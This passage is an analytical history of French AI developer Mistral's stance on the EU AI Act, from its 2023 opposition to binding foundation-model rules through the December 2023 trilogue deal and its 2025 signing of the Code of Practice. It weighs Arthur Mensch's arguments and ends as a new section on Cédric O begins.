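# Mistral AI and the EU AI Act: from opposing foundation-model rules in 2023 to signing the Code of Practice in 2025

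## What is Mistral, and which three sets of rules does this history concern?

Mistral AI is a French company that develops large language models, the AI systems that generate text and code and power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since 2023 it has been part of a dispute over how far the European Union should regulate the developers of these models. That year Mistral argued against binding rules, and the French government took the same side in the negotiations. The EU adopted binding rules anyway, in a law called the AI Act. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Mistral promised to publish an account of how it would handle severe risks from its models, and in July 2025 it committed to a code of practice that helps companies comply with the AI Act. The law, the code and the Seoul promise carry very different legal weight, and whether Mistral has kept its word depends a good deal on which one is meant.

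### The company

Three researchers founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, came from Google DeepMind. Guillaume Lample, the chief scientist, and Timothée Lacroix, the chief technology officer, came from Meta, where they had worked on the LLaMA language models. Mistral says the founders saw large technology companies closing off their work in 2022 and wanted to build "a European leader" that would stay open.

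Openness in this industry mostly means open weights. A language model consists largely of weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it. Developers that keep the weights private sell access through their own servers, and can change the model or cut a customer off. Publishing weights does not oblige a developer to disclose its training data. Nobody can recall the weights once others have copied them, which is much of the reason regulators are interested in open models.

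Mistral has both released open models and sold commercial services since its first year. Its first model, Mistral 7B, appeared in September 2023 under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits commercial use. ITPro's *Why Mistral AI could be Europe’s answer to US dominance*, published that December, reports that the model falls short of OpenAI's GPT-4 but beats larger models from Meta on a range of benchmarks. The archive of Mistral's blog shows that on 11 December 2023 the company announced both another open model, Mixtral 8x7B, and La Plateforme, its paid service for developers. In February 2024 it launched Mistral Large, selling access without releasing the weights. In May 2024 it added a "Non-Production License", which let people download certain models for research and testing but not for business use.

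The same mixture still applies to its largest model, Mistral Large 4, which Mistral previewed on 6 October 2026. The model has 1 trillion parameters, of which the preview version used 49 billion at a time. Mistral released the weights on 29 October. According to Le Café du Geek's *Mistral Large 4 dévoile ses poids* (2026), the licence lets anyone use, modify and commercialise the model, but a company reselling access to it must negotiate a commercial licence. Mistral offers a variant for advanced cybersecurity work only to selected partners under contract.

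Investors have put about €5.8 billion into the company over five funding rounds. ITHome's *法国人工智能企业 Mistral AI 在新加坡设立亚太总部，为政府开发定制 AI 模型* (2026) lists them:

- a €105 million seed round within weeks of the founding, at the time a European record;
- €385 million in December 2023;
- €600 million in June 2024;
- €1.7 billion in September 2025, of which the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML supplied €1.3 billion for a stake of about 11%;
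- €3 billion in September 2026.

Mistral's last funding round, led by Samsung Electronics, valued the company at more than €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists investors including the American firms Nvidia, BlackRock and Andreessen Horowitz, as well as two public bodies, the French state investment bank Bpifrance and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg. The co-leads included the Scaleup Europe Fund, which *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes as the European Commission's. The private investment firm EQT manages the fund, but the connection matters because the Commission also supervises Mistral under the AI Act.

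Mistral now employs more than 1,000 people. By its own count, it operates in 20 countries and works with over 125 large enterprises, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC. It trained Mistral Large 4 in its own European data centres, on 4,000 Nvidia chips over two months, according to The Straits Times' *France’s Mistral unveils ‘Le Chonk’, its latest model in sovereign AI push*. Mistral is very large for a European AI company but small by American standards. Boursorama's *IA : Mistral tente de revenir dans la course avec son nouveau modèle* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in early 2026 alone, roughly forty times Mistral's record round.

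Mensch spoke in 2023 of "creating a European champion". By 2026 the company's preferred word was "sovereign", meaning that a customer keeps control of its data, its models and the computers they run on. ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies* summarises a newspaper column in which Mensch made the case for such control, arguing that the owner of a closed model can raise its price, retire it or cut off access without notice. In June 2026, for example, the American developer Anthropic temporarily took two of its most advanced models offline. The Straits Times' *Mistral expands Singapore operations with science hub* attributes this to a US government directive against their use by foreign nationals.

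It is less clear how good an alternative Mistral offers. The consultancy Artificial Analysis ranks Mistral Large 4 as the most capable model from outside the United States and China, where the leading models are made. Some European customers have chosen other models because of price. DCNews' *CEO-ul unei companii AI avertizează* reports that the German search engine Ecosia replaced Mistral's models with Chinese ones, and that its chief executive said the change halved costs and improved performance. Mensch responded that sovereignty involves no sacrifice of quality or competitiveness.

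### A law about uses meets a technology without a fixed use

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 with rules based on how people use AI, and the adopted law keeps that structure. According to the Commission's *AI Act* page, the law sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications or scores people for credit. Most other systems face light duties or none. Regulators have to know what a system is for to apply these rules.

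A foundation model has no such single purpose. Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term in 2021 for a model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many uses. One company might build a recipe assistant on it, and another might use the same model to rank job applicants. Under the 2021 proposal, the second company would have had to meet the requirements for a high-risk system, even though it had not trained the model and might know little about its flaws. The firm that trained the model could have avoided most of the law's requirements.

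Diplomats had noticed this gap and were drafting language on "general purpose AI" during 2022. The issue became political after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Millions of people were now using a general-purpose model directly, and legislators had to decide whether its developer should have duties of its own, regardless of what others later did with the model. Mistral was founded five months later, during this debate, with general-purpose models as its main product.

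Negotiators in 2023 mostly used the term "foundation model", but the adopted Act uses "general-purpose AI model", or GPAI model, for roughly the same thing. The Act also has a stricter tier for GPAI models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic calculations a computer performs).

### Who makes EU law

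Three institutions had to agree on the Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and enforces some of them; its AI Office supervises the providers of GPAI models. The European Parliament consists of members whom voters elect directly. The Council of the EU brings together ministers from the 27 national governments. (The European Council, the summit of national leaders that Mensch addressed in November 2026, is a separate body and does not pass laws.)

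Ministers in the Council normally decide by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Four states with more than 35% of the population can block a law. France, Germany and Italy have close to half, so they could have stopped the AI Act with the support of one more government. This gave weight to the joint non-paper (an informal position paper) they circulated on 18 November 2023, which opposed binding rules for foundation models.

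Parliament and Council each settle their own version of a law first. They then usually reconcile the two in a trilogue, a closed negotiation between small delegations from both, with the Commission as broker. The delegations work through a table that sets the three institutions' texts side by side and write the compromise in the last column. Parliament and Council must still approve the result in formal votes, though they seldom reopen it. The final trilogue on the AI Act ran from 6 to 8 December 2023. Outsiders can compare the starting texts with the compromise, but because the talks are private, they can rarely show which argument or company changed a particular line.

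### Three instruments, three kinds of obligation

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies directly in every member state without national laws to implement it. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for GPAI providers have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties only since 2 August 2026. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) lists its main powers as demanding documentation, running its own evaluations of a model and requesting corrective measures. The Commission can also impose fines. The Act applies to Mistral because it places models on the EU market, whether or not it consents.

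The Seoul commitments, formally the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, are promises that Mistral and 15 other developers made in May 2024 at a summit hosted by the South Korean and British governments. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework stating which severe risks it tests for, what level of risk it would consider intolerable and what it does before a model reaches that level. The commitments created no regulator or penalty, but a company that ignores them risks damage to its reputation if other signatories, governments or journalists criticize it.

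The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) falls between the two. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the Code spells out how a provider can meet duties that the Act already imposes, many of them vaguely worded. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of the duty to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", which the law does not translate into practical steps. A signatory can rely on the Code to show that it complies. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, has the same duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

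Article 53 of the Act lets providers "rely on" codes of practice to demonstrate compliance, but it attaches a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a provider complies, only to European harmonised standards, which are formal technical standards. CSET therefore somewhat overstates the advantage of signing when it describes it as a presumption of conformity. Signing gives Mistral a recognised way to demonstrate compliance and probably an easier relationship with the AI Office, but no immunity. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Mistral is on the Commission's list of signatories alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and that the Code neither replaces the law nor exempts anyone from it.

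The Code's safety chapter calls for some providers to write a "Safety and Security Framework", which is easy to confuse with the safety framework in the Seoul commitments. Companies that made the Seoul commitments promised to publish their frameworks, but the Code's framework is mainly for the AI Office to read. CSET points out that the Code's signatories need to publish only a summary, and only under limited conditions. A company could therefore comply with the Code without keeping its Seoul promise.

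### Timeline

- **June 2023:** Mistral raises its €105 million seed round.
- **14 June 2023:** The European Parliament adopts its version of the AI Act, with duties for developers of foundation models.
- **30 June 2023:** More than 150 European executives publish an open letter against Parliament's version.
- **27 September 2023:** Mistral releases its first model, Mistral 7B, with open weights.
- **18 November 2023:** France, Germany and Italy circulate the joint non-paper.
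- **8 December 2023:** The trilogue ends in a political agreement that includes binding rules for GPAI models.
- **26 February 2024:** Mistral launches Mistral Large, without open weights, and announces a partnership with Microsoft.
- **13 March 2024:** Parliament approves the AI Act.
- **21 May 2024:** The Council gives the Act its final approval; on the same day, Mistral joins the Seoul commitments.
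- **1 August 2024:** The AI Act enters into force.
- **10–11 February 2025:** Paris hosts the AI Action Summit, the deadline for publishing the safety frameworks promised in Seoul.
- **July 2025:** Mensch joins other European executives in asking for a two-year delay of the Act.
- **10 July 2025:** The Commission publishes the Code, and Mistral commits to it within the month.
- **2 August 2025:** The Act's duties for GPAI providers begin to apply.
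- **9 September 2025:** Mistral announces its €1.7 billion round, with ASML as the main investor.
- **27 July 2026:** An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, takes effect and mainly postpones the deadlines for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.
- **2 August 2026:** The Commission gains the power to enforce the GPAI rules.
- **29 August 2026:** The AI Office sends GPAI providers its first formal requests for information; the Commission does not name the recipients, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes.
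- **8 September 2026:** Mistral announces its €3 billion round.
- **15 September 2026:** Mistral accuses some AI companies of using the current period to strengthen their market position, amid American calls to slow and regulate AI, in a statement covered by Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026).
- **30 September 2026:** Constantin (2026), in *'A cover for the negligence'*, reports Mensch's charge that the US safety debate has covered for negligence by Mistral's rivals.
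- **6 October 2026:** Mistral previews Mistral Large 4.
- **29 October 2026:** Mistral releases the model's weights, the subject of Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026).
- **13 November 2026:** Mensch urges the 27 EU leaders, meeting in Dublin, to move faster on AI and fund it better, according to Boursorama's *IA* (2026).
- **20 November 2026:** Mistral opens its Asia-Pacific headquarters in Singapore.
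- **3 December 2026:** Mistral unveils Crashtral, a model that simulates car crashes, as reported in CNA's *Mistral unveils new AI model for car crash simulation*.

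## Why did Mistral oppose binding rules for foundation models in 2023?

Mistral's Arthur Mensch opposed separate duties for companies that develop AI models, but accepted binding safety rules for products that use AI, such as a chatbot or a medical assistant. He believed that a model did no harm until someone put it to use, and that duties on models would protect large American developers from competition by newcomers like Mistral. Researchers, campaigners and an association of small technology firms wanted model developers to have duties as well.

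### The open letter of June 2023

The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023 gave foundation-model developers their own duties in Article 28b. Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, check the training data for bias, write documentation that let other companies build on the model lawfully, and register the model in an EU database. These duties would have applied to all foundation models, including open ones, whatever their purpose. Bram Vranken of the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory calls them "basically a duty of due diligence" in his Social Europe article *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*.

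On 30 June, executives published an open letter titled *Artificial Intelligence* against Parliament's version of the AI Act. Shin (2023) counted over 150 signatories in *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a ‘critical productivity gap’*, while RTÉ reported more than 160 in *Draft EU artificial intelligence rules could hurt Europe*. They included executives from Siemens, Renault, Airbus and Carrefour. All three of Mistral's founders signed, although the company had not yet released a model. Cédric O, the former French minister who led Mistral's EU lobbying, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, also signed.

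The signatories objected that Parliament would regulate foundation models "regardless of their use cases". They expected disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks, and warned that innovative companies could move abroad and investors could stop funding European models. They thought Europe had a lot to lose because language models would replace search engines and become everyday assistants, giving the countries that made them cultural as well as economic influence. They wanted the law to state only broad principles, and a new EU body of experts to work out the details in dialogue with industry and revise them as the technology changed.

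Dragoș Tudorache, who co-led Parliament's work on the Act, told Reuters that the signatories had not read the text carefully and had reacted to "a few who have a vested interest", according to The Next Web's *European companies hate the EU’s new AI rules* (2023). A vested interest would not make them wrong, but the signatories did not identify any particular duty as too expensive or estimate what compliance would cost.

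### Mensch's case for regulating uses

In late September 2023, Mistral released Mistral 7B without any moderation. Critics found that it would give detailed instructions for making a bomb, which Meta's Llama, ChatGPT and Google's Bard refused to do. "It was not a mistake," Mensch told a conference a week later, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He thought the best way to make AI safe was to build a model that could answer anything and then instruct it on what it may answer. The company making each application would be responsible for those instructions. A tutor for children and a research tool for chemists, for example, need different limits, and Mistral cannot know which one a customer is building.

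At the same conference, Mensch compared Mistral's models to a programming language. He repeated the comparison in a public statement on 16 November, which the software developer Simon Willison excerpted on his blog (Willison, 2023). Mensch called a foundation model the "engine" behind an application and argued that nobody can regulate an engine apart from its use. He gave the example of C, a language that programmers use for operating systems and other basic software. He noted that people can write malware in C, but governments ban the malware and protect networks against it rather than regulate the language. Mensch argued that language models are also a means of programming computers, only more abstract than C, and that "nothing in their behaviour justifies a change in the regulatory framework."

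Mensch put it more bluntly in December, on a podcast run by Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in Mistral. He argued that there was "no point" in regulating something neutral and that people were confusing models with applications (Midha, Mensch and Ermon, 2024, *Open Models (w/ Arthur Mensch) and Video Models (w/ Stefano Ermon)*).

Mensch thought model developers would still have to attend to safety under this approach. If the law held application makers responsible for faults, they would look for models they could control, and model developers would have to compete to supply such models. He called this effect "second order pressure" in a later interview, according to TubeGraph, a site that summarizes podcasts.

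François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, shared this view. In another passage that Willison quotes from that week, Chollet said that the technology needed regulation no more than databases or transistors did. But he saw a possible need for rules against reckless applications and against monopolistic behaviour by some model providers.

### Is a model like an engine or a programming language?

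The comparison with C is fair in that the developer of a general-purpose tool cannot foresee everything people will do with it, and no test can cover every use. But someone writing malware in C has to work out how it will function, while a language model can supply knowledge the user lacks or write the program on request. Mensch says models are more abstract than C, but that seems to me to weaken his argument, because a more abstract tool takes less skill to use.

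That November, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, made the related argument in *Protect the EU AI Act* that few other products can give people instructions for making malware, weapons or pathogens. It is debatable how much this mattered in 2023. Mistral 7B's answers about bombs showed that it lacked filters its competitors had, but they may have given people no more information than a search engine would have.

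The engine is a worse comparison, because the EU does regulate engines. Manufacturers of engines for excavators and other off-road machinery must show that an engine meets emission limits and get it approved before anyone builds it into a machine. This works because a laboratory can measure an engine's emissions on a test bench. The dispute over foundation models is largely about whether they also have safety-related properties that someone can test without knowing the final use.

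Mensch's critics thought foundation models needed rules of their own. The Future of Life Institute argued that a developer's choices about data and design affect how accurate and how biased every later application will be, and that application makers can only partly compensate. Stanford CRFM (2023), the university's centre for research on foundation models, added that developers disclosed too little for anyone else to judge their models, and often had the bargaining power to dictate contracts. *A law for foundation models*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, raises the possibility that models have capabilities their developers did not foresee. Such a capability exists before anyone builds a product on the model, so a rule about products gives nobody a reason to look for it in advance.

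Product rules also don't cover people who use a model directly. If someone downloads open weights and uses them to write fraudulent emails, there is no application maker to hold responsible. Criminal law still applies to that person, as it does to the malware author in Mensch's example, but usually only after the harm is done, and only if the police can find them.

Fortune (2023) illustrated the proposed division with OpenAI's products. The rules would apply to ChatGPT but not to GPT-4, the model behind it. OpenAI makes both, so this would have changed little about who was responsible for ChatGPT. The division mattered much more for Mistral, which by November 2023 had published a model for others to build on but had no chatbot of its own.

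### A recruitment tool with a fault in its model

Suppose a company with ten employees uses Mistral 7B to build software that ranks job applicants. It tests the software with pairs of identical CVs under different names and finds that applicants with North African names rank lower. It then hides the names, but a gap remains on real CVs because the model responds to other clues, such as the languages an applicant speaks. The company finds nothing wrong with its own code and traces the fault to the model.

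Recruitment is a high-risk use in both schemes, so the company must assess risks, test and document its software, and make human oversight possible. Mistral's obligations differ between the two schemes. The right-hand column below follows Parliament's June 2023 version of the Act.

| Stage | Rules for applications only | Duties for model developers too |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral prepares to release the model | Mistral decides what to test and what to publish. | Mistral must look for foreseeable risks, including discrimination, reduce them, and check its training data for bias. |
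| The company starts building | The company works with whatever Mistral has chosen to publish. | Mistral must provide documentation that helps the company meet its own duties. |
| The company finds the bias | The company must correct it or keep the tool off the market. | The company has the same duty. |
| A regulator investigates | The company must answer for the tool. Mistral has no duty under the Act to explain or repair the model. | The company must answer for the tool, and Mistral must show that it met its duties for the model. |

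If the law covers only applications, the company can retrain the model on its own examples, add a correction, switch to another model or abandon the product. It can retrain Mistral 7B without permission because the weights are open. But it cannot inspect the original training data, so it may struggle to tell whether it has removed the bias or only hidden it from its own tests. It also has no warranty, because the Apache 2.0 licence offers the model as is. Other companies that build recruitment software on Mistral 7B have to discover the same fault for themselves.

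Mensch would answer that the company can switch to a competitor with a less biased model, which gives Mistral a reason to fix its own. This works only if customers can detect such faults and compare models before they commit to one. Large customers might manage that, but a company with ten employees probably has neither the staff to do it nor much influence over its supplier.

Duties for Mistral would not have solved the whole problem either. Mistral might have tested for discrimination in general and still missed this case, since it did not know that anyone would use the model to rank CVs. The company ranking the CVs would still have needed to run its own tests. Jascha Bareis therefore exaggerates in *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) when he claims that leaving out model developers shifts "all compliance and liability costs" to the companies and public bodies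 downstream, which have costs under both schemes. Without duties for model developers, they lose information and a regulator who can question the developer. The adopted Act also divides duties between model developers and the companies that build on their models, as Teichmann sets out in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026).

### Would duties on models have favoured large companies?

Mensch worried that a small developer would struggle with compliance costs that Google or OpenAI could easily absorb. But the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small companies and has 45,000 members, wanted rules for foundation models, as the Future of Life Institute noted in *Save the EU AI Act*. Far more small firms build on models than develop them, and those firms stood to gain if the developers took on some of the compliance work.

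Stanford CRFM asked developers who complained about the burden of compliance to say which duties were especially onerous, and made its own informal assessment of what a compromise proposal would cost them. Of the sixteen pieces of information that every commercial developer would disclose, it judged that thirteen would have a "minimal" cost, because developers already had the information or needed it for their business. It expected "some cost" for listing data sources, summarising the data, and describing risks and the steps taken against them.

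These estimates weaken the claim that any binding duty would cripple a small developer, but they do not settle it. The researchers left out legal costs, which may be a large part of a startup's compliance costs. They also estimated the costs of their own proposal, which would have required less of most developers than Parliament's version. They gave no figures for the stricter duties they proposed for the most influential models, such as outside audits, though they expected these to cost little compared with building the model.

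The large companies did not welcome these duties. In an October position paper, Google (2023) asked legislators to reject a special tier for general-purpose systems "at scale" and to confine regulation to high-risk applications, with a separate code of practice for developers of the most advanced models. This is close to what Mistral wanted. Google was evidently not asking for the rule to keep competitors out, but Mensch could still have been right about its effect, since a rule that is costly for Google can be proportionally worse for a small competitor.

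### Mensch's objection to two tiers

One way to protect small developers was to reserve the heaviest duties for the most powerful models. Spain, which chaired the Council's negotiations in late 2023, supported such a system. All developers would have had some transparency duties. Developers of "high-impact" models would also have had to let testers try to break the models' safeguards before release and let outside auditors examine the models afterwards. Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* gives the economic reasoning: large developers can better afford to comply, and a failure at a small firm with few customers does less damage.

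Mensch also rejected this in his November statement. He thought the intention was good, but that the threshold would hold back newcomers without large legal teams, while established companies could afford to cross it. Mistral intended to compete with the largest developers, so an exemption for small models would be of little use to it. If legislators insisted on tiers, he preferred to sort models by testing their capabilities after training or, failing that, by the computing power used to train them. He considered the draft's category of "highly capable" models too vague.

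A badly placed threshold could have this effect, but it is less clear that every threshold would. Training one of the most powerful models requires a great deal of money for chips and researchers, and a company that can raise it can probably pay for safety tests and lawyers too. Mistral had raised €490 million by the end of 2023. According to TubeGraph, Mensch said in his later podcast interview that compute thresholds and compulsory testing were manageable for Mistral, although he still disagreed with them.

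Others feared that a threshold based on computing power would leave out too many models. A Verfassungsblog article of 13 December 2023 cited Mistral's latest model as a sign that developers were making smaller models more capable, and so as a reason not to judge risk by size alone.

### Open release

Mensch also feared that the Act would discourage developers from publishing their weights. He told TIME in 2024 that he saw no risk in open-sourcing models, "only benefits". In his November statement he argued that publishing a model exposes it to the most rigorous scrutiny, because outsiders can examine and modify it.

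Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, shared part of this concern. It supported work on rules for foundation models but warned in *The AI Act and Foundation Models Considerations for Trilogue* that the Act could favour proprietary AI over open-source research. Some proposals would have been difficult to reconcile with open weights. For example, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) recommends that developers release models in stages and pass an independent assessment before putting them on the market. A developer that publishes its weights cannot limit the first release to a few customers or withdraw the model if something goes wrong.

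This is a good argument against requiring an open developer to monitor or recall copies it no longer controls, but not against duties the developer can fulfil before publication, such as testing a model and documenting its limits. If anything, testing beforehand is more important because nobody can withdraw the weights. Mensch's claim that open release has no risks is much harder to defend than his claim that it has benefits.

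### What Mistral was willing to accept

Mensch wanted binding law for AI products, with stricter rules for a medical tool than for entertainment. In a November statement, he dismissed voluntary commitments as having little value. On this he disagreed with the French, German and Italian governments, which had proposed codes of conduct for model developers in a joint non-paper. He agreed with the Future of Life Institute, which objected that companies could ignore such codes. Digital Watch reported that month that Parliament also refused to rely on self-regulation and would accept codes only in addition to transparency duties for all foundation models.

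He also accepted that model developers have some responsibility. At the October conference he said that companies like Mistral should give application makers the tools to restrict what a model does, but he did not call for a law to require it.

The June letter had gone further. It listed a duty of care in model development, standard labels for AI-generated content and safety testing before the introduction of new models as "requirements that must be enforced". Two of these concern model development itself, which is hard to reconcile with Mensch's position in November. He argued then that only uses need regulation, and he opposed any binding duty that applied to a model regardless of its use, even one limited to the most powerful models. A joint letter is an imperfect guide to what each signatory believed, and one of them, the law professor Philipp Hacker, had himself proposed rules for foundation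 models. Still, Mistral's three founders signed it, and in June they were apparently willing to accept enforceable safety testing of models, provided that an expert body, rather than the law itself, worked out the details.

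## How did Mistral and the French government press their case, and did it change the law?

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to remove binding rules for foundation models from the AI Act. They failed, and the deal that negotiators reached in December imposes duties on every developer of general-purpose AI models. But it requires much less of most developers than the European Parliament had wanted. Mistral had good access to the people making these decisions, and France and Germany pointed to companies like it when they objected to the rules. The effect of Mistral's lobbying on the result is harder to establish, because the governments had their own reasons and American companies were asking for similar things.

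### Access in Paris and Brussels

Mistral had only about twenty employees in 2023, but it reached senior officials quickly. The lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that just over two months after Mistral's founding, company representatives discussed generative AI with Roberto Viola, head of DG Connect, the Commission's digital policy department. Many other companies wanted the Commission's attention that summer. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* shows that the Commission's meetings on AI peaked in June and July, just after Parliament had settled its version of the law.

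President Emmanuel Macron invited Mistral and Dust, another French AI startup, to dinner at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote on Twitter afterwards that for the first time he had said something one week and seen the state make an announcement based on it the next. Corporate Europe Observatory takes this as a sign that the dinner influenced France's position on the AI Act. But the quoted words do not mention the Act, and Polu may have meant an announcement about something else, such as public funding.

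Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O. He advised Macron on the digital economy from 2017 and was digital minister from March 2019 to May 2022. He joined Mistral at its founding as a shareholder and adviser. He and two others initiated the open letter of June 2023, and he wrote that Parliament's rules for foundation models were "counterproductive" and would in effect prohibit European language models. O and Mensch also sat on an advisory committee on generative AI that Élisabeth Borne, then prime minister, set up. Its other members included representatives of Google, Meta and Renault.

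Like Mistral, Germany's Aleph Alpha developed language models. Corporate Europe Observatory counts twelve meetings between the firm and German ministers or state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, from June to November 2023. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended the government's cabinet retreat in August. In October, French, German and Italian officials met technology companies to discuss industrial cooperation on AI. Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, said afterwards that Europe needed "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI".

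### The talks break down

The Council's version of the Act, from late 2022, would have applied some of the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI, but left the difficult details to the Commission to settle later. Parliament wanted to write the duties into the law itself. By October 2023, negotiators were discussing Spain's tiered system, which included independent audits for the most capable models. DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023) notes that negotiators seemed close to agreeing on it at the trilogue of 24 October.

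The agreement collapsed at a technical meeting on 10 November, when several large member states asked to withdraw the tiered approach. France and Germany led the opposition, arguing that the rules would hurt domestic companies such as Mistral, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. Parliament's representatives walked out because Spain, which was negotiating for all 27 governments, no longer had a clear mandate, Table.Media (2023) reported. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told IAPP that as he left the room he would have put the Act's chances at 10% at most.

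Parliament had limited time to find a compromise before the European elections in June 2024. On 15 November Brando Benifei, who co-led its work on the Act with Dragoș Tudorache, said that one solution might be to leave foundation models out of the main text and let a new AI body and later Commission decisions deal with them. He added that he did not want this outcome.

### What the joint non-paper proposed

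France, Germany and Italy circulated their joint non-paper on 18 November. It opens with the principle that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such," as quoted by TechInformed from a Reuters report. The governments argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI, so rules for all foundation models would contradict the Act's approach. Mensch had made much the same argument in public two days earlier.

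The governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead of legal duties. It is unclear what would have been mandatory. Baker McKenzie (2023), a law firm, describes commitments that bind the companies that sign up to them, but also self-regulation for all AI providers. Developers could have avoided the code by not signing if it bound only its signatories. A code that every developer had to join would have been closer to a law, though one without penalties at first. The code was to follow principles that the G7 countries had recently agreed in their "Hiroshima AI Process", according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

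The most concrete requirement was a model card, a document describing how a model works, what it can do and what its limits are. According to Agence Europe, developers would also publish the model's intended uses and the results of bias studies. This information would have helped companies choose between models. But a developer could meet such a requirement by reporting a problem without fixing it, whereas Parliament also wanted developers to reduce foreseeable risks.

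The code would have applied to small developers as well as large ones. An earlier idea was to bind only the major providers, most of them American, but the three governments worried that customers would then trust smaller European companies less, as The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explains. They were therefore asking more of Mistral than if they had proposed exempting small companies.

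A European body for AI governance would have written guidelines for the model cards. The governments also thought European technical standards could help the rules keep up with new technology.

France, Germany and Italy proposed no sanctions at first. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reports that the governments would consider a sanctions regime only after systematic breaches of the code, a "proper" analysis of the failures and an assessment of their impact.

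The company whose recruitment software ranked applicants unfairly because of a fault in Mistral 7B might have been warned before it started building, because the non-paper would have required Mistral to publish the results of its bias studies. But Mistral would not have faced a fine if the model card left out something important. Even repeated omissions would only have started a discussion about whether to introduce penalties.

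A Parliament official told Euractiv that the non-paper was "a declaration of war". In Verfassungsblog, Jascha Bareis asked how a rule could be mandatory if nobody enforced it. He also wrote that the proposal had no sanctions mechanism, a slight overstatement, since the governments left open the possibility of adding one. On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government that leaving out foundation models would make the Act "a historic failure".

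The non-paper differed from Mistral's position on codes of conduct, since Mensch thought little of voluntary commitments. The codes were closer to what Google and Microsoft had asked for. In March, for example, Microsoft had lobbied an MEP for voluntary commitments.

### The December deal

National officials discussed the dispute on 21 November and, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, EU Member States to meet on 23 November*, scheduled another meeting for 23 November to try to break the deadlock. Meanwhile, the Commission proposed a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) describes this compromise as the basis for further talks. The final trilogue began on 6 December and took about 36 hours. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* reports strong disagreement over law enforcement in the last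 hours, so foundation models were only one part of a larger bargain.

The deal kept binding duties for all GPAI models and added stricter ones for those with systemic risk.

| | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Joint non-paper, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Binding duties for developers | Codes of conduct | Binding duties, with codes of practice to help companies meet them |
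| Models covered | All foundation models | All foundation models, whatever the developer's size | All GPAI models, with extra duties for those with systemic risk and some exemptions for open models |
| Risk reduction | Required for all models | Not required beyond what a code might say | Required for models with systemic risk |
| Disclosure | Documentation and an entry in an EU database; for generative models, also a summary of copyrighted training data | Model cards, including intended uses and bias studies | Documentation and a summary of training data |
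| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines |

The three governments lost on the main question, since the duties are in the law and the Commission can enforce them. Their idea of a code survived, but as a way to meet those duties rather than a substitute for them. Developers below the systemic-risk threshold also did much better than under Parliament's text, because the Act does not require them to identify and reduce risks. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in early 2024 that GPT-4 was the only system above the threshold. Mistral's published models were well below it.

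The non-paper does not explain all of this difference. The tiered compromise of October had already reserved the strictest duties for the most capable models before the three governments objected to it. The clearest loss from that compromise is the requirement for independent audits. The Act requires developers to test models with systemic risk but does not itself require an outsider to do it. That change is important but much smaller than the gap between Parliament's text and the final law.

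Mensch told Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us", but he still objected to some of the transparency rules, which he feared would force Mistral to reveal trade secrets. Andrulis said "a lot of work" had led to late improvements.

France was also slow to accept the deal. On 11 December Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it would no longer produce or invent. Nine days later, the digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, told the French Senate that the government was continuing discussions to protect Europe's capacity to innovate. France's remaining concerns reportedly included trade secrets and the burden on companies. But France could not block the Act alone, and Germany announced its support at the end of January. On 2 February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the text.

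### The conflict-of-interest charge against Cédric O

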